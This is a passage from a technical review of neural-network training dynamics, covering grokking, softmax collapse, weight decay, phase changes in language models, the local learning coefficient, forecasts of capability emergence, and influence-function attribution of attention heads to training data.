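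Gradual changes inside a network can have a sudden effect on its answers. Suppose that, on an unseen question, the memorising part of the network adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer and the general part adds 3 to the score of the right one. If these are the only two possible answers, the right one gets a probability of 12%. If the memorising part's contribution gradually falls to 4 and the general part's rises to 6, that probability rises to 88%. The network's answer switches when the general part's contribution overtakes the memorising part's.

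These measures could not have predicted the improvement, because they depend on frequencies that researchers knew only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no threshold for telling when test loss was about to drop. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is retrospective in this way. Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's effective complexity, without knowing the algorithm, but so far they have mostly matched it to known events after the fact.

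### Circuit efficiency

The cleanup phase suggests that weight decay prefers the general solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason. They argue that a general circuit can produce the same output scores as a memorising circuit with smaller weights, and call this greater efficiency. With weight decay, training minimises

L + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

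where L is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖ is the weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights) and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once both circuits exist, shifting weight from the memorising one to the general one lowers the second term without raising the first. If the general circuit is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and generalises later. In a simple simulation, the test loss never fell if the general circuit was less efficient, and it fell immediately if both circuits were equally quick to learn.

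Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of data, because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit already covers it. Suppose, for illustration, that a general circuit always needs 400 units of squared weight and a memorising one needs a quarter of a unit per example. The two are equally efficient at 1,600 examples. The memorising circuit is more efficient with fewer examples than that, and the general circuit is more efficient with more.

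Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them mainly on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| With more data, memorising circuits need more weight for the same output, but general circuits don't | Confirmed, by comparing networks trained on random answers with networks that had generalised |
| A network that has generalised will return to memorising if it continues training on too few examples | Confirmed, with a sharp fall to near-zero test accuracy below a critical number of examples |
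| Test accuracy after this reversal doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay | Confirmed |
| Near the critical number, the two circuits may coexist and give middling test accuracy | Clear in at least 6 of 200 runs, one of which ended at 83% |

The reversal, called ungrokking, is the most impressive of these results. The network lost a perfect rule by training on correct examples of it, all from the set it had already seen. Few other explanations would have suggested trying this. The fourth result is weaker support because the theory allowed middling accuracy but didn't require it.

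The theory doesn't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn. It also relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues didn't use in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues therefore call their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Another explanation concerns how the network first fits its training data. If small changes to the initial weights θ₀ are enough, the output f stays close to a linear approximation:

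f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

While the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, training only changes how the network combines the features in ∇f(θ₀), which are essentially random and stay almost fixed. Researchers call this lazy training. It can fit the training questions without finding the rule, so the network generalises only after its weights have moved far enough for it to learn new features.

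On this account, grokking shouldn't require weight decay, and larger initial weights should make it more likely. Both predictions have some support. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay in shallow networks trained with a squared-error loss, as *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) describes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, by making the initial weights very large. They attributed the effect to the weight norm itself, so their result fits more than one explanation.

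Some evidence also counts against the general claim. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise in the settings where shallow ones had. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, which can't learn new features. A switch to learned features may therefore explain the delay in many networks, but it can't explain every case.

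### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues ask why deeper networks usually fail to generalise without weight decay. In their account, once a network gets every training question right, it can lower the loss just by multiplying all its output scores by the same factor. If there are two possible answers and the right one scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the scores raises the gap to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing any answer. In their networks, updates to the output layers soon pointed mostly in the direction that scales up the scores, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

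The scores then grow until the arithmetic fails. Computing the softmax involves the sum 1 + e^−m, where m is the right answer's lead over all the other answers combined. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this sum to 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The gradient that raises the right answer's score then becomes zero, and useful learning stops. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

They tested the explanation with two interventions. StableMax replaces the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows much more slowly. It allowed networks to generalise without weight decay, even while their weights grew. An optimiser called ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient g that only rescales the weights:

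g⊥ = g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)]·θ

With ⊥Grad, networks generalised without memorising first, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This is good evidence that rescaling contributes to the delay. The StableMax result is harder to interpret because StableMax also changes the loss function, which could help for other reasons.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, keeping the ordinary softmax but rearranging the calculation so that the small term no longer disappears. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and corrected networks both reached 61% test accuracy. The standard network then hit the rounding limit and its accuracy fell to 23%, while the corrected network's rose to 85%. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the correction raised final test accuracy from 94% to 100% and made generalisation faster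 in all five runs.

Rounding errors therefore interfere with grokking, but they can't be the whole cause of the delay, because the corrected networks with weight decay still memorised first and generalised later.

### How weight decay affects the delay

If weight decay has to wear down a memorised solution, doubling it should halve the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes roughly this prediction and tests it with ten runs at each strength, λ:

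| λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 made generalisation about six times as fast. The paper's formula also accounts for differences in weight norm, but the adjusted times still fell by about 30% when they should have stayed constant. The prediction is therefore approximate, and it fails completely outside a limited range. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a similar rule exactly for linear models, with a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and β the momentum. The delay in modular addition followed the same scaling.

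Manir and Rupa varied weight decay, depth and activation function in networks trained on addition modulo 97. In four-layer networks without attention, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. At 0.002, the networks couldn't even fit the training questions.

This narrow range affects their other comparisons. Two-layer networks generalised in four of five runs, four-layer networks in none, and eight-layer networks, which had extra stabilising connections, in three. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need stabilising, but the four-layer result is poor evidence about depth. Those networks had a λ of 0.002, and four-layer networks generalised in every run of a later experiment with less weight decay, a higher learning rate and wider layers.

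The effect of the activation function also depended on these settings. With the lighter weight decay, networks using GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, generalised after an average delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 196,800 for ReLU networks. With the heavier weight decay, GELU networks never generalised and ReLU networks did so in two of five runs.

Manir and Rupa also found that five networks of the same width generalised at similar weight norms, although their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This suggests that the norm must fall below a threshold before a network generalises, but they ran each network only once and did not intervene on the norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that the norm causes the delay, but also lists evidence against this. Golechha found grokking on images and film reviews while the norm was increasing. In another study, researchers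 took a sparse part of a network that had generalised, and it learned faster than a full network with the same norm.

Two other 2026 papers support a more limited role for the norm. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares networks with matched norms and finds that their representations concentrate in fewer directions just before generalisation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model in which generalisation can be delayed without any weight decay. Weight decay changes the length of the delay or determines whether the model reaches a given test accuracy.

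### Model size and the race to memorise

A large enough network could either memorise the training data or learn the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether the faster process determines if grokking occurs. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all divisions modulo a prime p, with ten runs for each combination, and measured two times:

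- The generalising time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.
- The memorising time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% training accuracy on equally many questions with random answers, which it can only memorise.

The smallest models learned neither the training questions nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised at once, and only models above a higher size threshold grokked. This threshold was above the estimated size needed to memorise the training answers. For p = 113, storing the 6,328 answers takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye estimated that their models could store 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough, but models somewhat larger than that still generalised without delay.

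The threshold was close to the size at which memorising became faster than generalising. Larger models did both faster, but their memorising time fell more steeply. It depended mainly on f, the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill:

memorising time ≈ 12.07·e^(11.1·f)

A model takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that would fill half of its capacity, but only 37 to memorise data that would fill a tenth. Across ten primes, the order of the crossing points matched the order of the thresholds almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.988), but the crossing points were typically about 48% too high.

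Song and Ye then extrapolated to larger primes, which have more training questions and so take longer to memorise. Their formulas predicted that above p ≈ 168, no model size would grok in every run. This was true at 193, 197 and 199, but they found five exceptions between 173 and 191. The measured generalising time may include some memorising, because both can happen in the same run. The formulas also need new constants for each training set-up.

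An experiment by Prieto and colleagues also supports this idea. They replaced the separate symbol for each number with a random 14-digit binary code, which made the training questions harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together. The rule was the same, so the way the data represented the numbers must have caused the earlier delay.

The newer evidence suggests that a delay occurs when a network memorises faster than it generalises, and that the length of the delay depends on how quickly something then moves the network away from the memorised solution. Weight decay often does this, and circuit efficiency is the best-tested explanation of why it helps the general solution. But the weight norm doesn't have to fall, since the StableMax networks generalised as theirs rose. Softmax collapse explains well why learning often stops without weight decay. The role of feature learning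 is less clear, because most of the 2026 experiments varied training settings without testing whether the features had been fixed beforehand.

### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

In these experiments, a network trained on the same few thousand examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text about once. The loss on each new batch, computed before the model has trained on it, therefore already measures generalisation to similar text. This leaves little room for the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Barez and colleagues note that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

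Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, argue that a form of grokking occurs even in LLM pretraining. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

Li and colleagues had to adapt the definition of grokking. They count a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it is low and stays close to its final value. They measure generalisation by accuracy on benchmark questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, after light fine-tuning to follow instructions. Grokking means that benchmark accuracy rises well after the loss on related training text has levelled off. They matched groups of texts with groups of questions and found that these delayed rises happened at different times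 for different groups, which they call local grokking. The delay was longer for groups of text that the model memorised later.

They also looked for internal changes during the delay. For each text, they listed the experts that the model mainly used in each layer, then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into another's. For example, turning "3, 1, 5" into "3, 2, 5" takes one substitution. This distance fell after the model had memorised the texts, which means the model was processing related texts in increasingly similar ways. The choice of experts also became more consistent from one layer to the next. Across checkpoints, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with the distance and 0.92 to 0.99 with the consistency. It had no similarly reliable relationship with training loss.

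These measurements show that the model keeps reorganising after its loss on particular texts has settled. There are several reasons to doubt that this is grokking:

- **Memorisation.** A text can count as memorised before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.
- **Different tests.** In modular arithmetic, the training and test questions are of the same kind. Here, one curve measures next-token prediction on web text and the other measures correct answers to benchmark questions. The second skill may simply take longer to learn.
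- **Selection.** The researchers grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly. Any group of questions chosen this way will show a rise at that point, so the sharpness of the rise is partly a result of the method.
- **Correlation.** The correlations come from at most ten checkpoints of one model, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

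The theory of Varma and colleagues also gives a reason to expect language models to learn more smoothly. In modular addition, the network learns memorising circuits quickly and general circuits slowly, with no circuits in between. Predicting text involves many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them, so improvements in some could overlap with improvements in others.

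An experiment closer to the original ones would use a kind of text that a model sees many times during pretraining. Researchers could hold back some examples of that kind and compare the model's loss on the seen and held-out examples over time. Grokking would then have its usual meaning. Researchers could also vary the number of repetitions to test whether easier memorisation lengthens the delay before generalisation.

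## Phase changes: sudden steps in training and what they show

A phase change is a short stretch of training in which a network's behaviour or internal structure changes sharply. The formation of induction heads is the best-known example in language models. The term comes from physics but is looser here, because the change can take thousands of training steps.

A model's score, behaviour or internal structure can change suddenly during training even if the other two do not. The score is a number that researchers compute from the model's outputs, such as the share of answers that are exactly right. The behaviour is the set of probabilities behind those outputs, and the structure is whatever produces those probabilities, such as an attention pattern. In grokking, for example, test accuracy jumps while the circuit that generalises grows gradually.

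Chen and colleagues, who studied grammar in BERT, locate a break in a curve f at the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If accuracy is 50% at step 15,000, 51% at step 20,000 and 62% at step 25,000, then with Δ = 5,000 the value at step 20,000 is 11 − 1 = 10 percentage points. The formula picks out a training step on any curve, even one that bends only gently, so using it to find when a sharp change happened requires separate evidence that there was one.

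### Can the metric create the jump?

The dispute about sudden abilities began with model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that the jump often comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

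Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

Steady progress on single tokens looks like failure followed by sudden success when a metric gives no credit for partly correct answers. Quanta Magazine reported that this happened with addition problems. When researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, scores rose gradually with model size.

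The objection explains some jumps but not all. The token-loss difference rose suddenly as induction heads formed, even though it is calculated from the loss and has no all-or-nothing threshold. Chen and colleagues also found that the breaks in BERT's training remained when they used continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another kind of evidence, in which models that differ only in their random seed fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. The average performance of such models can rise smoothly even if each model improves suddenly.

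A logarithmic time axis can also make a change look sudden. If a score rises steadily from step 10,000 to step 100,000, the rise takes up 90% of an ordinary axis but only a fifth of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on an ordinary axis, so a logarithmic scale can't be responsible for them. Chen and colleagues used the size of the weights as the axis instead of training steps, and their breaks remained.

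### How a smooth loss can hide steps

A language model's total loss usually falls smoothly, but some of what the model learns may still improve suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe the quantisation model, a theory that Michaud and other researchers proposed in 2023. According to this theory, models learn separate units of ability, each possibly in a sudden step, and some units occur in the data more often than others.

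For example, suppose the k-th most common skill adds 1/k² to the loss until the model learns it, which takes time proportional to k². Once the model has learned n skills, the remaining loss is about 1/n. Since n grows with the square root of the training time t, the loss falls as 1/√t. The curve looks smooth although it consists of steps, and its shape depends on how common each skill is in the data.

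Following the loss on single tokens can reveal some of these steps, but one token may depend on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore also split the loss by direction in the space of weights. For a token x and a set of perpendicular directions b, their method, POLCA, uses

change in loss on x ≈ Σ (b·∇L(x)) × (b·Δθ), summed over the directions b

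plus a correction for curvature. Here Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints. If the gradient is −0.5 along one direction and the weights move 0.2 that way, the loss falls by 0.10. If the gradient is 0.3 along another and the weights move 0.3, the loss rises by 0.09. The token's total loss hardly changes, although two larger changes occurred. POLCA adds up the changes along each direction and groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

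The researchers tested this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that require carrying a 1. In the best of these groups for carrying, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. They also found grammatical groups in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, such as tokens where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence.

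These results are good evidence that the total loss hides distinct skills, but weaker evidence that the model learns each of them suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues report that 36% of the POLCA groups in the addition task had a hidden breakthrough after the total loss had levelled off. They dated the breakthroughs with the same formula as Chen and colleagues, so even a gentle bend in a group's loss curve could count, as long as it came late. POLCA also produces a separate set of groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to find a group with a high share of carries.

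### Internal changes that come first

In BERT, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. Chen and colleagues found two sudden changes within this drop. At the first, the model developed an attention pattern that links grammatically related words. The pattern then levelled off while the loss kept falling, until the second change, when the model gained the grammatical ability that fails to develop without this pattern.

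Comparing finished models would not have revealed this connection, because among models trained from different random seeds, those with a stronger attention pattern were no better at grammar. Penalising the pattern throughout training revealed another phase change at about step 6,000, when the models seemed to adopt a different useful strategy. The final models were worst when the researchers lifted the penalty during this change, so a model may be unusually sensitive to its training conditions during a phase change.

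Factual recall offers a more detailed case. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies, each with a name and six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on sentences with new wording, so it couldn't succeed by memorising text. Learning had three phases:

1. The model learned how common each answer was overall. If there were four equally common birthplaces, this would give a loss of ln 4, or 1.39.
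2. The loss stayed at that level for a long time.
3. The model learned which facts belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the model paid increasing attention to the person's name when predicting a fact. Zucchet and colleagues argue that until this attention forms, the error in a predicted fact produces little useful gradient at the name, where the model needs to store the association. They tested this by training new models that used attention patterns from one checkpoint of an earlier model in place of their own. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because they favoured the words that indicate the type of fact over the name.

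The plateau's length was also almost proportional to the number of people in the data, which suggests that a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the facts are specific to that person. Lack of repetition can't be the whole explanation, since the model with borrowed attention patterns skipped the plateau without seeing anyone more often. But those patterns came from a model that had already seen many biographies, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of repetition from that of attention. Making some people much more common in the data shortened the plateau but slowed learning about the rest.

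### From one saddle point to the next

One theory attributes plateaus and steps to the shape of the loss. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero even though the loss could still fall in some direction, like the top of a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle point and speeds up once the weights have moved far enough away.

Suppose a network has to learn two independent patterns, with strengths of 3 and 1 in the data, and represents each as a product of two weights:

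L = ½(3 − a₁b₁)² + ½(1 − a₂b₂)²

If the two weights in a pair are equal, their product u grows at a rate of 2u(s − u), where s is the strength of the pattern. Starting from u = 0.001, the products reach 10% and 90% of their final values at these times:

| Strength in the data | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.55 |

The loss falls from 5 to 0.52 by time 1.70, then only to 0.41 by time 2.35. Between those times, the network is close to a saddle point where a₁b₁ = 3 and a₂ = b₂ = 0. The gradient for a₂ is proportional to b₂, and the gradient for b₂ is proportional to a₂, so neither can grow while both are zero.

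In this example, the network learns the stronger pattern first, so the data determine the order of the steps. Barez and colleagues report the same result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. They add that the link to realistic transformers isn't fully established.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory offers another account of steps, based on how many different weight settings work almost equally well. Take all the settings near a trained solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, their volume shrinks as

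V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

when ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The next table shows three possible losses for a network with two weights, u and v:

| Loss above the minimum | Low-loss region | Shrinkage when ε is 100 times smaller | λ | Directions with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc | 100 times | 1 | 2 |
| (u + v)² | Strip | 10 times | 1/2 | 1 |
| u⁴ + v² | Flattened oval | About 32 times | 3/4 | 1 |

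In the first case, the data fix both weights. In ordinary statistical models with d parameters, λ is always d/2. The second case comes from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026). Only the sum of the weights matters, so u can rise as long as v falls by the same amount. This makes the solution effectively simpler. The third case has as many curved directions as the second but a higher coefficient, so λ can contain information that ordinary curvature does not.

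The theory predicts steps in Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible solutions against the data instead of following a gradient. With n training examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

F ≈ nL + λ·ln n

where L is the loss per example. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a coefficient higher by 5. The simple one is better up to about 4,170 examples, and the complex one is better beyond that. A small increase in the amount of data can therefore cause a sudden switch. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so for ordinary training this is only an analogy.

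Researchers can't compute λ exactly for a transformer, so they estimate it. They sample weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) argue that these estimates don't reflect patterns in the data weaker than a cut-off, which depends partly on the sampling settings. The estimate could therefore miss a rare skill.

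### Five stages of a small language model

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes inside each stage:

| Steps | Main changes |
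|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

Other random seeds gave similar stages. The match is encouraging because the coefficient was computed without knowledge of induction heads, whereas the progress measures for grokking relied on knowing the mechanism. But the researchers chose their measures of internal change from what they already knew about such models, and found no change for the longest stage. They also identified the stage boundaries on a logarithmic time axis. The stage in which induction heads form covers 17% of training, so it is not very abrupt. Although the paper's title uses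 the word "drives", the researchers leave establishing a causal link to future work.

The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads formed, which suggests the model became simpler. Neither theory explains this well, since both mainly describe moves towards more complex solutions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) gives an example with a clearer reason. A one-layer transformer with two attention heads learned to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. At first the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they copied separate ranges, and the coefficient fell, even without weight decay.

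The final mechanism depended on a seemingly minor property of the examples, the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. When the gap averaged 4.7, the division lasted to the end of training. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed lists with large gaps, lowering the average to 2.2, one head eventually began to suppress the numbers that the other copied, even though the task was still sorting.

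*Embryology of a Language Model*, by Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), returns to the 3-million-parameter model to look for structures that nobody had specified in advance. The team slightly varied each attention head's weights and measured whether changes that raised the overall loss also raised the loss on a particular token. This gave 16 numbers per token, one for each head, which they turned into a two-dimensional map.

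At step 900, different kinds of tokens were mostly mixed together. They later separated into groups, including word endings, numbers and repeated pairs, with the repeated pairs separating from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The map also showed an unexpected group of spaces and line breaks, which the team attributes to a mechanism for counting them. The maps were similar for four random seeds. Even at the end of training, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens, so the finer groups reflect a small part of it. A group on the map gives researchers a reason to look for a mechanism, but they still need an intervention to confirm one.

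### Does the coefficient add anything to curvature?

Ji and colleagues compared these geometric measures with a known circuit in a much larger model, Pythia-1B. They followed the model through all 154 checkpoints on a task with nested brackets, in which it must close the most recent open bracket first. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured the ordinary curvature of the loss for each of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, or how sharply the model's predictions changed when they moved that component's weights.

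When a component's curvature increased between checkpoints, the effect of ablating it tended to increase too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But curvature correlated almost as well (0.50) with the typical ablation effects across the model. Total curvature therefore mostly tracked a trend that all the components shared, which makes it a poor guide to where a mechanism is forming. A narrower measure, the curvature when a component's output is scaled up or down, tracked that component's ablation effect almost perfectly. This is partly to be expected, because scaling an output down slightly is nearly a small ablation.

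In this test, the coefficient provided almost no information beyond ordinary curvature, with the additional terms changing the estimate by about 0.03% when the weights stayed close enough to preserve the model's predictions. The usual sampling method behaves differently because it moves weights by several times their own size, which changes the predictions. Earlier estimates for models of this size may therefore not describe the region immediately around the trained weights. The usual method did detect something beyond curvature, but it was again a shared trend that didn't identify the important components.

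Pythia-1B learned the bracket task gradually and reached 60% accuracy, so the experiment didn't test a sudden step. The match between geometry and ablation at the final checkpoint was also much weaker on natural text, with a correlation of 0.16 instead of 0.64. The result also doesn't directly contradict Hoogland and colleagues. In a second small transformer, trained on linear regression, they found that summary statistics of curvature didn't show the clear stages that the coefficient did. Ji and colleagues used the full range of curvatures for each component, and nobody has yet checked whether that would show the same stages.

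### Predicting a step before it happens

As with grokking, researchers dated the grammatical attention pattern, the recall circuit and the five stages only by going back through saved checkpoints.

Induction heads are the main exception. Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses batch size and context length to estimate when they form, so it gives the same estimate for every run with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted the differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. The models learned to copy repeated sequences at different points between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

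The warning sign was a previous-token head reaching a score of 0.10. This happened a median of 975 steps before copying, and its timing predicted the order in which the runs began copying, with a correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

Howe then set a rule that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning, and tested it on new runs. The rule was right for all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and for nine of ten with a different artificial language. But halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the delay. A second rule, that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning, was right for all five runs at a new learning rate, but it is much less precise. After a warning at step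 5,500, it allows any step from 6,105 to 7,480, a range about four-fifths as wide as the spread of the original 30 runs.

A useful warning rule must also avoid false alarms when the ability isn't going to appear. Howe trained models that couldn't develop induction because their text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the rule gave no false alarms. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the rule gave false alarms in all ten runs that couldn't develop induction. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in the model's behaviour at the same time.

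Other forecasts extrapolate across model size. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability to do it appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fits a curve to how the model size at which the ability appears changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extends the curve to very little data. According to Barez and colleagues, this can predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it doesn't predict when the change will occur during a training run.

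Howe's method requires a known precursor, and most abilities don't have one. It also requires many training runs to calibrate the delay, and other runs in which the ability can't develop, to measure false alarms. A company that trains its largest model only once has neither set of runs at that scale, so it would have to rely on smaller models and assume that the timing carries over.

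## From mechanism back to training data

In several earlier experiments, researchers changed a general property of the training text, such as how repetitive it was, and observed which mechanisms formed. Researchers can also start from a mechanism, such as one attention head, and ask which training examples caused it to form. Finding those examples doesn't show what would have formed without them, because the remaining text might have produced the same head a little later.

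The direct way to answer both questions is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million examples would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effects and then retrain a few times to check the estimates.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a chosen quantity f would change if one training example z counted slightly more in the training loss. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the average loss, at weights θ. Giving z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum to approximately

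θ − ε·H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move less in directions where the average loss rises steeply. The change in f per unit of ε is the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

For example, take a model with a single weight w that learns from the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(w − t)² for each number t. Training brings w to their average, 3. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the number 6 is −3, so the influence of 6 on w is 3. Removing one of three examples amounts to setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that w will fall by 1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 would actually bring w to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The formula gets the direction right but misses a third of the change because it is accurate only for small values of ε.

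Large networks cause further problems. Barez and colleagues note that training rarely stops exactly at a minimum and that H often has no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The result estimates how the network would respond if it had to stay close to its current weights and predictions, which isn't quite the same as full retraining. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the new matrix has a trillion entries, so a common approximation uses two matrices with a million entries each.

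### Influence on a single attention head

Most studies choose f to be the model's loss on a test example. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces it with a measure of what one component does, and includes only that component's weights, c, in the gradients and the curvature:

I(z) = −∇f(c) · H(c)⁻¹∇L(z, c)

For an induction head, f measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct token in repeated random sequences. A text with a positive influence should therefore strengthen the head. The researchers also tried measuring only where the head attends, but this was worse at identifying useful texts, presumably because an induction head also has to copy the token it attends to.

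Restricting the calculation to one component makes it feasible, taking 384 GPU-hours for OLMo-2-7B, but leaves out indirect effects. A text might help an induction head by strengthening a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the formula would not count that effect.

### Removing and repeating the most influential texts

To test the estimates, the researchers retrained four small Pythia models through the period when the heads form (the experiments mentioned earlier in connection with in-context learning). For the smallest model's induction head, this period was steps 1,000 to 1,999, which contain about a million text samples. They scored every sample and selected the 100,000 with the highest influence. They either removed these samples, by ignoring their gradients, or inserted extra copies.

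In all four models, the removed samples made up just under 10% of those scored. Removing them slowed the formation of the induction head, and adding copies of them sped it up. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar.

Besides repetitive LaTeX and XML, the most influential samples included program code, database rows and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. In a stricter control, samples with the same repeated word sequences and similar sources strengthened the heads less than the samples chosen by influence, so the method detects more than simple repetition. In OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top samples included more lists, tables and templates that repeat a structure with different words. The researchers didn't retrain those models, so the effect of these samples is untested.

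The induction heads ended up similarly strong whether the researchers removed the influential samples or repeated them. The paper calls these samples necessary for the circuit to develop, but this result supports only the weaker claim that they are necessary for it to develop at its normal pace. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. If a head forms once enough influence has accumulated, removing half of that influence would double the time this takes without changing the outcome.

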